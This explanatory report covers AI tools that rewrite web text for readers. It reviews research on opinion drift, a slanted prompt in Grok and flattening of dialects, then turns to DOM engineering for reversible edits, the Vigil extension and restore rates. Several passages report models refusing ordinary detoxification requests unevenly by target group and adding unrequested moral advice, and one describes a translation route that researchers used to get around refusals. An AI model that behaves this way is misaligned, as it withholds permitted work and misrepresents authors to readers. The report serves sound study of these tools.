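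The assumption that m is below 1 may also be wrong, because real edits don't always pull opinions towards a single point. The evidence on this is mixed. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of a model than among those without one. However, participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may already have had weaker opinions.

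In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and then edited a version by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT until it reflected their opinion. Over 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that a model had written some of them. The writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, on a scale of 0 to 100, in the versions by a model. This result doesn't fit a formula that pulls both sides towards v, because the rewrites moved both sides outwards.

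In a later experiment, Röttger and colleagues tested whether such changes affect readers' opinions. The model's version moved readers 2.87 points further than the writer's own paragraph did when the model had greatly altered how the writer came across, but there was no detectable difference when it had altered this only a little. This supports the idea that altered text can influence readers, though the alterations were largest where the original writing was weak, so better writing may explain part of the effect.

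### When only some people use the tool

Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts. They estimated a rewrite's effect from Gemma's actual edits instead of assuming it was linear, and applied it only to some users' posts. The average opinion moved further as more people used the tool. When 60% used it, the final change was up to 8.9 times the average shift from rewriting everyone's initial opinion once. These changes of opinion were simulated, and nobody has measured the effect on a live platform.

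These simulations covered writers who use a tool, whereas a browser extension changes everything its user reads without changing what other people read. We can use the same equations for that case, keeping the numbers from the worked example and assuming that everyone pays equal attention to everyone else.

If only one person has the extension, that person settles at 0.516 and everyone else stays at about 0.5. If half the population has it, the users settle at 0.54 and the others at about 0.527. The others never see a rewrite, but they hear from people who do. A popular extension could therefore also affect people who don't use it, while a little-used one would affect mainly its users.

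### A lean in the instructions

A leaning can also come from the company that writes the prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the model Grok to give readers background on posts. It adds context instead of replacing text, but it is still a tool for readers. They ran X's published prompt on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and collected 1,170 claims.

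For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated claims about the same posts, the researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points. They then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. The guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" added about 20 points to the gap, and without it there was no significant lean.

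The posts were from 2016 and covered one topic, so the lean may go in a different direction in other posts. The models' edits to posts about abortion leaned the opposite way, which suggests that one sentence in a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model.

A reader would struggle to notice any of this from one page. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* uses the term "covert political bias" for habits such as adding caveats to only one side's claims. Each caveat may be defensible, but the pattern appears only across many responses. A developer can look for it by giving a tool matched passages from opposing sides and comparing the results.

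### Which insults get softened

A tool can also treat groups differently by refusing to rewrite some texts. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify hateful and offensive English posts while preserving their meaning. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection of posts, and were highest for a collection that had many explicit names of groups. The researchers also counted a rewrite as a refusal if the model added moral advice. On a web page, that advice could appear to be part of the author's post.

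To compare targets, they divided each target's share of the refusals by its share of all the posts. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. If 10% of the posts concerned nationality, about 16% of the refusals would.

The ratios don't separate the effect of a post's target from the effect of its toxicity. The models generally refused posts more often when they were more toxic, and the posts about nationality may have been more toxic than the others. Another model, Phi-4, labelled the refusals and the targets. Its refusal labels agreed fairly well with those of two human annotators, at 0.67 and 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement.

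Refusals also varied by language. Spanish posts had the highest rates, above 40% for one model, and Chinese posts the lowest, at 0.44% for GPT-4o mini. The posts came from different collections, so the language may not be the cause. Im and colleagues suspect that the models are worse at recognising unsafe content in Chinese. If so, the low refusal rate doesn't mean that they detoxify Chinese posts better.

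The researchers used this difference to work around refusals. When they translated English posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini detoxify them and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. But each translation can change a fact or lose a qualifier, and they used only an automatic similarity score to check the final meaning.

Refusals may be less of a problem for ordinary political posts. In the Twitter test by Tsirtsis and colleagues, eight of the nine models refused less than 2% of requests. But when a tool does refuse, the reader probably still sees the original insult. Someone who installed it to avoid abuse would be less protected from the kinds of abuse it more often refuses to rewrite.

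### Dialect and minority voices

Models can also make people sound more alike by replacing phrasing from less common varieties of English. For *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) collected 1,490 emails, posts and news texts, many of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. They asked five small open models to make the texts more professional and grammatically correct. In one example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became a request to complete the task and respond promptly.

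The models removed 71.5% of the politeness markers, such as "kindly" and "respected sir", compared with 37.1% of the distinctive vocabulary. Removing "kindly" doesn't change what is being requested, but in Indian English the word also signals respect for someone of higher rank. Similarity scores were a poor guide to these losses, and the model with the highest score removed the most markers. No speakers of these varieties rated the rewrites, so the study can't show how much the losses would matter to them.

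*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that, after a passage in African American English, all six open models tested assigned a higher probability to a continuation in Standard American English than to a matching one in the dialect. This may be partly because the dialect is rare in written text. The results varied more when the researchers asked the models to choose between two continuations. After a passage in the dialect, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the dialect one 63.4% of the time.

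Another result in the same paper is more relevant to a browser tool, which must first decide what needs rewriting. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of posts changed label (positive, negative or neutral) when translated from African American English into Standard American English. A tool that relies on such labels might soften one person's post and leave another's alone, even though both say the same thing. The paper tested how models continue and label text, so it doesn't show how often they would standardise the dialect in a rewrite.

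Studies of other kinds of writing have found similar effects. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had three older models polish Reddit stories and research papers. Variation in the writing's complexity fell by 21% to 50%, even though most rewrites had very high similarity scores. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet's revisions of personal narratives reduced variation in 78% of 58 stylistic features. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), rewriting made British authors' research abstracts much harder for a classifier to recognise. In the worst case, it identified only 11% of them.

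This flattening can change who readers think is speaking. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were about four times higher for the model's versions. Readers also tended to think the writers had more education and higher incomes. On-page rewriting could have the same effect on a whole comment section, so that an immigrant's complaint about a landlord might seem to come from a well-off graduate. But none of these studies used a prompt for neutral rewriting, and a tool that replaced only a hostile phrase would keep much more of the writer's voice.

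### Can developers reduce the lean?

There is some evidence that a developer can reduce the problem by writing a better prompt, choosing a better model, or generating several versions and picking the best, but none of these reliably removes it.

Prompts have had mixed results. When Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, the increase in apparent extremity went from 7.4 points to 6.2, which wasn't a significant improvement. Navneet and colleagues had more success with a prompt to preserve "cultural voice and regional expressions", which reduced the loss of markers by 29%. But for one model, the share of cases where a word survived but lost its original social meaning rose from 8% to 23%. The Grok audit suggests that removing a slanted instruction may work better than adding a general request for fairness.

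Choosing a different model can help a lot. gpt-5.6-luna reversed posts by opponents of feminism less than a third as often as Gemma did, although most of its errors were still in one direction. In the test of regional English, the worst model erased nearly six times as many markers as the best, Qwen3 8B. But Qwen3 8B also had the lowest similarity scores, so it may have changed more of the meaning. Overall, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT altered readers' impressions of writers by about the same amount.

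The best-supported way to limit unwanted changes is to generate several versions and choose among them. Röttger and colleagues trained models on readers' ratings to predict how a paragraph would come across, then used those models to choose the version closest to the writer's stance. This cut the increase in apparent extremity by 54.6%. In a smaller test, Navneet and colleagues picked the best of five versions by a combined score for similarity and lost markers, which reduced the loss of markers by 31%.

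Software made the choice in both tests, so the tests don't show whether readers would choose well from a list of alternatives. A longer list won't help if every version leans the same way. Warnings may not help much either. When Röttger and colleagues told writers that a model tends to make opinions seem more extreme, the writers edited its text no more often than before.

Writers liked the more faithful versions less. They preferred the model's paragraph to their own 58.9% of the time without selection and 48.8% with it, probably because the selected versions also made the writers seem less clear and confident. Readers who want a calmer page might similarly prefer the smoother version to the one that best preserves the author's opinion, so a developer who relied on user ratings alone could choose the less faithful tool.

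## How is an edit to a web page made so that it can be undone?

A browser tool undoes a rewrite by putting back a saved copy of the original text. This restores the text exactly, however bad the rewrite is, as long as the tool saved the copy before the edit and the page hasn't changed since. The tool needs the copy because a paraphrase discards information, so the original can't be worked out from the rewrite. For example, "The council gutted library funding by 4%" and "The council trimmed library funding by 4%" could both become "The council reduced library funding by 4%", which doesn't show which verb the writer chose. A model could only guess, and the models in Liu's benchmark rarely undid slanted edits even when they recognised the slant.

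The alternative is to fetch the page from the publisher again. Firefox's built-in translation feature requires readers to reload the page to see the untranslated text. In Mozilla's *Consider reverting the translation without reloading the page*, a public discussion among engineers and users, the engineers worried that restoring text on a page that keeps changing could put it back incorrectly, and they considered a reload simpler and safer. One user objected that reloading can wipe out a half-completed form or submit it twice. This user often has to check the original wording of government forms because Swedish has several words for "incorporation". Chrome and Safari restore the text without reloading, and the request for Firefox to do the same was still open in March 2026.

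Reloading the page would work even less well for on-page rewriting, because a social feed may return different posts the second time, and a post's author may have edited or deleted it.

Mozilla's *Replace content of webpage's text nodes with translation content* describes an earlier Firefox design, from 2014, whose code kept the original and translated text in memory and could switch the page between them. The code skipped any element that had gone missing, though the engineer who wrote it wasn't sure whether that would ever happen.

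### From the page to the model and back

A rewriting tool extracts the page's text, finds the passage to change, sends it to a model, checks the answer, replaces the passage, marks the change, and restores the original if the reader asks. Browser translators have done most of this for years, and Mozilla publishes the code Firefox uses for it.

The browser's document tree holds a page's words in text nodes, which are pieces of plain text inside paragraphs, links and buttons. An extension goes through the tree and collects these nodes, skipping any it shouldn't change. When Firefox translates a page, it skips code and the boxes where people type, because the text in those boxes belongs to the user. It also skips the wording of a form's submit button, since translating it could affect what the form sends. A rewriting tool needs at least these exclusions, or it could change text the reader is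 still writing, for example by softening a complaint.

Names also need protection from automatic rewriting. The web developer Stefan Judis found that Chrome's translation feature had changed the developer Cory House's name to "Cory-Haus" on House's own website. Page authors can prevent this by adding the attribute `translate="no"` to the element that contains the name. There seems to be no standard way to ask software not to paraphrase text.

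To edit a passage, the tool first has to find it on the page. If a model flags "gutted" as a loaded word, that word may occur several times, so the tool needs its position or some of the words around it. The model may also need surrounding text to understand the passage. *LLM-for-X* (Teufelberger, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that brings language models into other applications. It can send the surrounding text along with a selected passage, labelled as context so that the model doesn't include it in the answer.

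Firefox translates text on or near the screen first, and it cancels a request if the reader scrolls elsewhere or the text changes. It keeps up to 5,000 recent translations in each of its caches, which it empties after ten minutes without use. It also keeps a list of its own output so that it doesn't translate a translation, which can produce garbage. A rewriting tool has a similar problem, because a model given its own neutral sentence may change it again.

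A temporary cache like this is not a safe place for the originals. If Firefox discards a translation, it can make another, but a tool that discards the only copy of an original cannot restore it. The tool has to keep every original for as long as its rewrite is on the page.

Before the tool replaces any text, ordinary code can reject a model's answer that is empty, far too long, or missing a number or quotation from the original. A second model could look for subtler changes, but the reader would wait longer. Page text may contain instructions aimed at the model, so the tool should treat every answer as untrusted and insert it only as plain text.

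Firefox then updates the page in batches every 25 milliseconds. During each update, it pauses the code that watches the page for new text, because that code could otherwise treat Firefox's own edits as changes made by the page.

### Replacing and restoring safely

The replacement and restore steps can be fairly short. In this simplified version, a "post" is whatever block of content the sentence belongs to:

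```
rewrite(node):
    original    = node.text
    fingerprint = hash(post containing node)
    rewritten   = ask_model(original)        # may take seconds

    if rewritten fails the checks: stop
    if node.text ≠ original: stop
    if hash(post containing node) ≠ fingerprint: stop

    saved[node] = {node, original, rewritten, fingerprint}
    node.text   = rewritten
    show_mark(node)

restore(node):
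    record = saved[node]

    if node has left the page
       or node.text ≠ record.rewritten
       or hash(post containing node) ≠ record.fingerprint:
           show record.original in a side panel
           stop                              # leave the page alone

    node.text = record.original
    remove_mark(node)
```

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that software computes from a longer text, here the post's author, link and wording. Even a small change to that text almost always produces a different code. For a post it has rewritten, the tool has to compute the hash from the original wording, or every rewrite would register as a change made by the page.

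The first function checks the page again after the model answers, because it may have changed during the wait. The check and the replacement run without a break, so the page's own scripts can't change the text between them.

The second function checks whether the page has changed before restoring the saved text. Suppose a tool rewrites the blogger's sentence about the library cut, and the blogger then corrects the figure from 4% to 6%. Putting the saved text back would bring back the error under the blogger's name. If the website had instead reused that part of the page for someone else's post, the tool would insert the blogger's insults into that person's post. Showing the saved text in a side panel, with a note that the page has since changed, lets the reader see the original without misrepresenting the current post.

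Tools for writers often don't need to keep their own undo history. LLM-for-X can insert a model's answer as though the user had pasted or typed it, so the application's undo command can remove it. An ordinary web page has no undo history for text that an extension changes, so the extension has to keep one.

Saved text could fill the computer's memory during a long browsing session. The Firefox engineers suggested keeping the originals in a WeakMap, a store that allows an entry to be discarded once nothing else is using its node. This suits a restore button, which doesn't need the original text of a node that is permanently gone.

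### Links and formatting inside a sentence

The pseudocode assumes that a sentence is a single text node, which is often false. If the blogger had linked the words "gutted library funding" to the council's budget, the browser would store the sentence as three text nodes, one before the link, one inside it and one after it. A model that received the whole sentence as plain text might return "The council reduced library funding by 4%" without the link, so the reader could no longer click through to the budget to check the claim.

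Translation software has the same problem. If it uses an ordinary translation model, it has to remove the formatting before translation and put it back in the right places afterwards (*TransIns*, 2021). It can find those places using word alignments, which record which word in the translation corresponds to which word in the original. Mozilla's *Add Functionality to Reconstruct HTML for Translated Text* describes a plan to rebuild links and other formatting in Firefox this way.

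Mozilla's *Alignments fail to match nodes that are out of vocabulary* describes what happens when an alignment is missing. In a Spanish sentence about best-selling video games, the word "Nintendo" was a link. Firefox translated the sentence correctly but added the link again at the end, so the page read "Nintendo's best-selling video game sagasNintendo." In another test of the same sentence, the link at the end was empty, so the reader had nothing to click.

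A general language model doesn't normally return word alignments. A developer could instead put numbered placeholders around each link, tell the model to keep them, and reject any answer that omits or repeats one. This check would catch lost links but not links around the wrong words.

Rewriting each piece of text separately is simpler and leaves the links in place, but the model can't move words from one piece to another. The reviewer of Firefox's 2014 design pointed out a similar problem with translations. "I miss you" should become "Tu me manques" in French, but if "I" was in italics and "you" in bold, the software would have produced "me Tu manques" because it kept the formatted pieces in their English order.

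A tool that replaces whole elements also has to save the elements themselves, not just a copy of their HTML. A link rebuilt from HTML may look the same but no longer respond to the page's own scripts.

### Pages that redraw themselves

Many websites use React, a library for building pages that update without reloading. React keeps a record of what the page contains, including references to individual text nodes, and updates the page from that record. If other software replaces one of those nodes, the record no longer matches the page.

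Turashov, in *Why React App May Be Broken By Google Translate Extension*, reproduced the resulting crash with a button that showed the words "Like it" and a heart icon. Google Translate replaced the text node with new elements containing the translation. Turashov then clicked a checkbox that was supposed to remove the words and leave the heart. React tried to remove the original text node from the button, but the node was no longer there. The browser reported an error, and the whole application disappeared, leaving a white screen.

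npm's *eslint plugin react google translate* offers a tool that looks for code likely to cause this problem, which it describes as common and known to both React and Google. The problem also affected a test version of Mozilla's website for developers, which went blank under Google Translate, according to Mozilla's *Make sure beta pages work with google translate*. *How we made Elm and Google Translate work together* concerns the same conflict in Elm, another way of building web pages.

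A page can also fail without crashing. Suga's *Google Translate compatibility* (2025) describes a dashboard on which form values and status messages stopped updating. React was still changing the original text nodes, but those nodes were no longer on the page, so users kept seeing old translations. The developers reduced the problem by excluding important text from translation and wrapping other text in protective elements, but warned that there was no complete fix. In a rewriting tool, outdated text may be worse than a crash because the reader has no reason to suspect it.

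Turashov notes that React would have kept working if Google Translate had changed only the characters inside the text node. React needs the node to stay in place, but the text inside it can change. The pseudocode above therefore changes only the text. React can still overwrite the rewritten text when its own data changes, in which case the restore function finds different text and leaves it alone.

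Marking the changed text can still break the page. The obvious way to highlight a phrase is to wrap it in a new element, which alters the page's structure. React's *Manipulating the DOM with Refs* advises developers not to add or remove anything inside elements that React manages, because the page may display incorrectly or crash. It is safer to use the browser's built-in method for colouring text without adding elements, or to label the change in a side panel.

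An extension should also wait until React has finished loading before it changes the page. Some sites send the browser a finished page, and React then takes control of it. If an extension changes the page before that happens, the page may not match React's record of it. According to React's error message, browser extensions can cause this mismatch, and React will regenerate the affected part of the page. The rewrite would then appear briefly and vanish.

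### Endless feeds

Many social feeds remove posts from the page when they are far out of view and rebuild them if the reader scrolls back. A rebuilt post has new text nodes containing the publisher's wording, so a tool that recorded only the old nodes would not recognise it. The tool needs to identify the post by its link or content. It should also record whether the reader restored the original, because otherwise an automatic mode will rewrite the post every time it reappears.

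Watching for new posts can slow the page down. According to Mozilla's *Improve Performance of TranslationsDocument Mutation Observation*, Firefox's code for detecting new text significantly delayed loading on sites such as YouTube when automatic translation was on. The engineers considered having the code wait briefly instead of reacting to every change immediately.

But the original text stays on the screen during any wait. In the discussion about Elm, a developer observed that new text flashes in its original language before Google Translate replaces it. This is harmless in a translator, but a person who wants to avoid abuse will already have read it.

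### Copying, searching and screen readers

Someone who copies a rewritten sentence and quotes it in an email misquotes the author, perhaps without ever finding out, because the words are the model's. An extension can detect copying and add a note about the rewrite. It could also substitute the original, but this might confuse someone who expected to paste the words on the screen.

In-page search has a related problem, because the browser searches the text currently on the page. If a friend recommends a blog post that says the council "gutted" library funding, and the model has replaced that word, a reader who searches the page for "gutted" will find nothing.

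Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, read the rewrite but may not announce a coloured underline that marks it, so the mark has to exist as text that a screen reader can find. Pages also contain text mainly for screen readers, such as image descriptions and button labels, which Firefox translates along with the visible text. If a rewriting tool ignored this text, a blind person might still hear an insult that sighted people no longer see. A grey box over a post hides it only from sighted people, unless the extension also hides the text from screen readers.

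### Vigil in detail

Kang and colleagues built Vigil, the Ghent extension, from four components. The content layer extracts text, tracks what is on the screen, and displays highlights and rewrites. The side panel contains the controls and explanations. The inference runtime runs a small language model inside the browser, separately from the controls. The message router passes information between the components.

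Plugins detect the triggers, and other developers can add their own plugins. Each plugin reports the type of trigger, how severe it is, where the phrase is and why it might influence a reader. One plugin searches for word patterns for 14 types of trigger, and another asks a language model to look for the same types. A third detects moralising language in English and German.

The side panel lists each suspect phrase and, besides the "Rewrite" and "Restore Original" buttons, offers "Alternatives" and "Hide".

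Vigil has four privacy tiers, which determine where the text goes:

| Tier | What analyses the text | Where the text goes |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | A list of word patterns | Stays in the browser |
| In-browser model | Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model | Stays in the browser |
| Local model | A model that the reader runs with a program called Ollama | Stays on the reader's computer |
| Cloud | A larger model on a remote server | Goes to the company that runs the server |

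A list of patterns can find suspect phrases but can't write replacements, so a reader who wants rewrites without sending text out of the browser has to rely on a model with only about a billion parameters. Even the larger models in the tests of *UnBias-Plus* sometimes invented content, so there is probably a trade-off between privacy and fidelity, which Kang and colleagues didn't measure.

The median time was 0.03 milliseconds for patterns, 3.4 seconds for the in-browser model and 3.9 seconds for the cloud. Vigil saves results, so checking the same text again takes no time. These times seem to be for detection, in which case a rewrite would add a second wait.

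A delay of a few seconds is acceptable after a click, but not for a feed that someone is scrolling through. If 20 new posts appear every minute and the in-browser model handles them one at a time at 3.4 seconds each, it needs 68 seconds to process each minute's posts and falls steadily behind.

Vigil's automatic mode analyses each post as it comes into view. A tool that also rewrote posts automatically could cover each new post until the rewrite was ready, so that the original didn't flash on screen, but the reader might have to wait several seconds for the text to appear. The developer would also have to decide whether, if the rewrite never arrived, the tool should show the reader the text they wanted to avoid or leave the post covered, which amounts to hiding it.

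### How often might Vigil change innocent text?

Kang and colleagues tested Vigil's detection on the propaganda articles from *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, as a substitute for a benchmark of bias triggers. Its precision was 0.626, meaning that about 63% of the techniques it reported in an article were among those the annotators had marked there. Its micro-F1 was 0.533. This score combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of the marked techniques that Vigil found, after pooling the results for all techniques:

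> F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so R = (F1 × P) / (2P − F1)

With Vigil's figures, recall (R) is (0.533 × 0.626) / (1.252 − 0.533), or about 0.46. Vigil therefore missed more than half of the techniques that annotators had marked, and about 37% of the techniques it reported were ones they had not marked.

Vigil's scores measure how well it identifies the techniques an article contains, not how well it locates the phrases that use them, so they don't show that 37% of its rewrites would alter sentences that use no such technique. Vigil could correctly report that an article uses loaded language and still underline the wrong words. In the BAIT tests, models were much worse at locating triggers than at naming them, so Vigil's accuracy for individual phrases may well be lower than 63%.

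The articles also contained a lot of propaganda, averaging almost 17 marked examples each. On pages with less propaganda, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the results. But annotators also miss examples, so some of Vigil's apparent errors may have been reasonable.

Kang and colleagues deliberately favoured precision over finding every trigger. That is sensible for software that changes text, because a false alarm can alter a sentence that had nothing wrong with it, while a missed trigger leaves the page as it was. The plugin for moralising language scored higher, at 0.789 on a different benchmark, where the best system by the benchmark's creators scored 0.772. The 0.789 is a macro-F1, an average of the scores for the separate categories, so it isn't directly comparable with the score for detecting triggers.

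Vigil relies on the reader to catch false alarms. This can work when the reader sees the highlighted phrase and decides whether to click "Rewrite". If a tool rewrites posts automatically, the reader doesn't make that decision for each post and would have to restore the original to discover that the rewrite was unnecessary.

### Four ways to display a rewrite

| Display | What the reader sees | Main benefit | Main cost |
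|---|---|---|---|
| Silent replacement | Only the rewrite, with no mark | The least distraction | The reader takes the model's words for the author's |
| Marked replacement | The rewrite, with a mark and a way to see the original | The reader knows that something changed | The mark alone doesn't reveal what changed |
| Side by side | The original and the rewrite together | The reader can compare them | The hostile text stays on the screen |
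| Original first | The original, with a rewrite on request | The reader can judge the author's own words | There is no protection from the first exposure |

Silent replacement is easy to justify as a way to protect people at work. *ProxyLLM* (Jo and Seo, 2024) describes a Chrome extension for customer service staff who receive abusive messages. It covers each message in Gmail and, depending on a simple measure of the message's tone, replaces it with a politer version. Staff can select "original", "neutral", "positive" or a custom style, but Jo and Seo don't mention marking the messages that the extension changes.

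In a test of the "positive" style on ten invented complaints, GPT-4o mini rated their average tone at −0.48 before the rewrite and 0.28 afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. The test didn't check whether the complaints kept their meaning. Staff may well respond wrongly to a furious customer who comes across as mildly pleased, so they need some sign of the anger even if they don't need the insults.

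DeArrow, an extension that replaces titles and thumbnails on YouTube, makes the original easier to reach. The developer Ajay's page *DeArrow* listed about 32,000 Firefox users in July 2026. Users submit less sensational titles and vote on them, so a person rather than a language model usually writes the replacement. If nobody has submitted a title, DeArrow by default changes only the capitalisation of the original. According to the project's code page, published under the developer's username ajayyy, the extension's last step is to add a "show original" button whenever it has changed anything. The button therefore also marks the change, and readers don't have to open a settings menu to find it.

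Replacing titles, as DeArrow does, is easier than rewriting articles because titles are short and thousands of people may see the same replacement and vote against a bad one. A language model's rewrite of an obscure comment might have only one reader, who hasn't seen the original.

Side-by-side displays are common in translation. CloseX's *TranslateNext* can show the original and translated text paragraph by paragraph. LLM-for-X shows a writer both versions and highlights the differences before inserting anything. A reading tool could do the same when someone clicks on a marked sentence. The reader would then notice a missing "perhaps" or an invented reason much faster than by switching between the two versions.

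The best display probably depends on why the reader wants the tool. Someone who wants to recognise manipulation should see the original first, as in Vigil's ordinary mode, because the wording is part of the evidence. Someone trying to avoid abuse has good reason to prefer a marked replacement that can be compared with the original in one click.

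## What can restoring the original text not undo?

A restore button can put the author's exact words back on the page. But most readers probably won't press it, and those who do may keep some of the impression the rewrite gave them. "Reversible" can therefore mean three things:

- The tool can put the original text back.
- The reader is likely to ask for it.
- After reading the original, the reader believes what they would have believed if they had never seen the rewrite.

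Kang and colleagues credit Vigil with "full reversibility" in the first sense. Vigil collects no usage data, so they can't say how often people restore anything, and they leave studies of its users to future work. The evidence on the other two senses comes from website translation, content warnings and corrections to news stories.

### Will the reader put it back?

An automatic rewrite is a default, the option people get if they do nothing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. In yes-or-no choices, people were about 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option if they had to opt out of it than if they had to opt in. The effect varied a lot, with ten datasets showing no significant effect and two showing a significant effect in the opposite direction. Defaults had a stronger effect when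 people took them as recommendations, and someone who installed a tool to get calmer text would probably take its rewrites that way.

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default and 42% when it wasn't. When participants had to choose, with no default, 79% chose to donate. So the 42% was a poor guide to what people wanted, and a low restore rate would be a similarly poor guide to whether readers prefer the rewrite. The paper notes that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects of defaults.

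*Measuring the Effects of Human and Machine Translation on Website Engagement* (Kovacs and DeNero, 2022) has the closest data on how people use a "show original" button. It reports a randomised test on the websites of two software projects, with about 1.2 million sessions by visitors whose preferred language wasn't English. Some visitors saw a machine translation first and others saw the English original first, and both groups could switch between the two.

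Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024) describes an experiment on a mock social network in which participants chose at sign-up whether to see less sensitive content. After participants had browsed for a while, the researchers asked them whether they wanted to change that setting.

Experiments on blurred images suggest that people are much keener to see what software has covered. In *A nervous wait* (2023), 263 Americans spent five minutes on a mock Instagram feed that hid negative images behind a blur and a warning. The researchers excluded people who said they had uncovered images because they thought the task required it. In Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025), 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a week-long diary of the trigger warnings they saw and whether they then viewed the content.

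Facebook's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020) provides contrary evidence in the company's own figure for warning labels on about 40 million posts about COVID-19.

| What people saw first | What they could do | How often they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation of a website | Switch language | 0.20% of sessions on one site, 0.50% on the other |
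| The same websites in English | Switch language | 1.94% and 1.74% of sessions |
| A feed with the setting they chose at sign-up | Change the setting | 12% of people |
| A warning label on a post that fact-checkers rated false | Open the post | About 5% of the time |
| A blurred negative image | Uncover it | 70.7% of images on average |
| A trigger warning in everyday life | View the content | Nearly 90% of those who saw one |

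These figures aren't directly comparable. Facebook doesn't say how often people would have opened the same posts without a label. People who saw a website in their own language had little reason to switch to English, and about three-quarters of visits lasted less than 17 seconds. Someone reading a post about a local dispute might be more curious about the original.

Curiosity may explain the difference between Facebook's labels and the blurred images. People who see a post labelled false know roughly what they would find, while those who see a blur with a general warning have to guess. In *Beyond the blur*, Simister (2024) found that people uncovered images most often when the screen gave no information about the content, and least often when it did. In *To look or not to look*, Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024) found no evidence that people with higher rates of depression, whom such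 screens are meant to protect, were more likely to leave images covered.

A rewrite leaves readers even less to be curious about than a description does, because it is a complete sentence that makes sense on its own. It may not seem suspicious either. In an experiment in *Samply Stream API*, participants rated the correctness of paraphrased news at 3.60 on average and the original news at 3.62. They rated versions with added misinformation much lower, at 2.63. Readers might therefore notice if a rewrite invented something implausible, but they would have little reason to check one that only dropped the writer's anger.

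Restore rates for on-page rewriting are therefore probably closer to the rates for translated websites than to those for blurred images. At the rates in the translation test, between two and five readers in a thousand would look at the original. The rates were almost the same when a professional had done the translation. Kovacs and DeNero take this as a sign that the machine translations were good enough, but it could also mean that hardly anyone checks.

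Some people have complained that DeArrow's replacement titles for YouTube videos were sometimes unnecessary or ruined the fun. *DeArrow casual mode* (Ajay, 2025) describes a new mode, made in response, that lets users vote to keep original titles they enjoy, so that others who choose this mode don't have to restore them one at a time.

### Will the reader's beliefs go back?

Information can keep affecting people's reasoning after they learn that it is wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment. Three groups read about a warehouse fire. Two of them read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused it, and one of those two then reads a correction. When the researchers later ask what could have caused the explosions, the group that read the correction typically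 relies on the liquids less than the group that didn't, but more than the group that never read about the liquids.

The third group matters most for a restore button. If restoring the original fully undid a rewrite, readers who saw both would end up with the same beliefs as readers who saw only the original.

On average, misinformation has only a small effect on people's reasoning after it is corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05 between receiving misinformation with a correction and reasoning accurately, which was only just statistically significant. Corrections worked less well after a delay, or when people had seen the misinformation several times. A reader who restores a post within seconds is therefore probably better off than one who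 learns a week later that a tool has been softening everything. Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) respond to a critique of their own meta-analysis in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

In most of these experiments the first version contains a false claim, but a rewrite may contain none. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) is a closer comparison because it reports experiments on news that misleads without being plainly false. In one experiment, the researchers gave articles headlines that stressed a secondary point instead of the main one, then tested readers' memory and reasoning. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* quotes their conclusion that misleading headlines affect what readers remember of an article, even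 though the readers had the article in front of them. A mild rewrite could similarly influence how someone reads the restored original.

A rewrite also misleads mostly by implication. A reader may conclude that the blogger is a calm person with no strong feelings about the council, even though the rewrite never states this. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports experiments in which the psychologists Patrick Rich and Maria Zaragoza found that implied misinformation was harder to correct than misinformation stated outright. Restoring the blogger's sentence would show readers the anger, but not which of their earlier conclusions to drop.

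This comparison has limits. The rewritten sentence, "The council reduced library funding by 4%", is true, and the restored sentence doesn't contradict it. Any lasting effect is probably on the reader's impression of the author, and the evidence for that is weaker. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed results on whether retracted information continues to affect what people think of a person. One explanation is that it does so only when it fits with everything else they have read about that person. A tool that softened all of someone's posts would create that consistency, and restoring one post would leave the others softened.

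The opposite might also happen, with the original seeming harsher because the reader saw the polite version first. No published experiment appears to have tested either possibility. A suitable test would give one group the original, a second the rewrite, and a third the rewrite followed by the original, then ask all three about the author and the subject. If the third group's answers matched the first group's, restoring the text would have undone the rewrite's effect on their beliefs.

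### What happens away from the page

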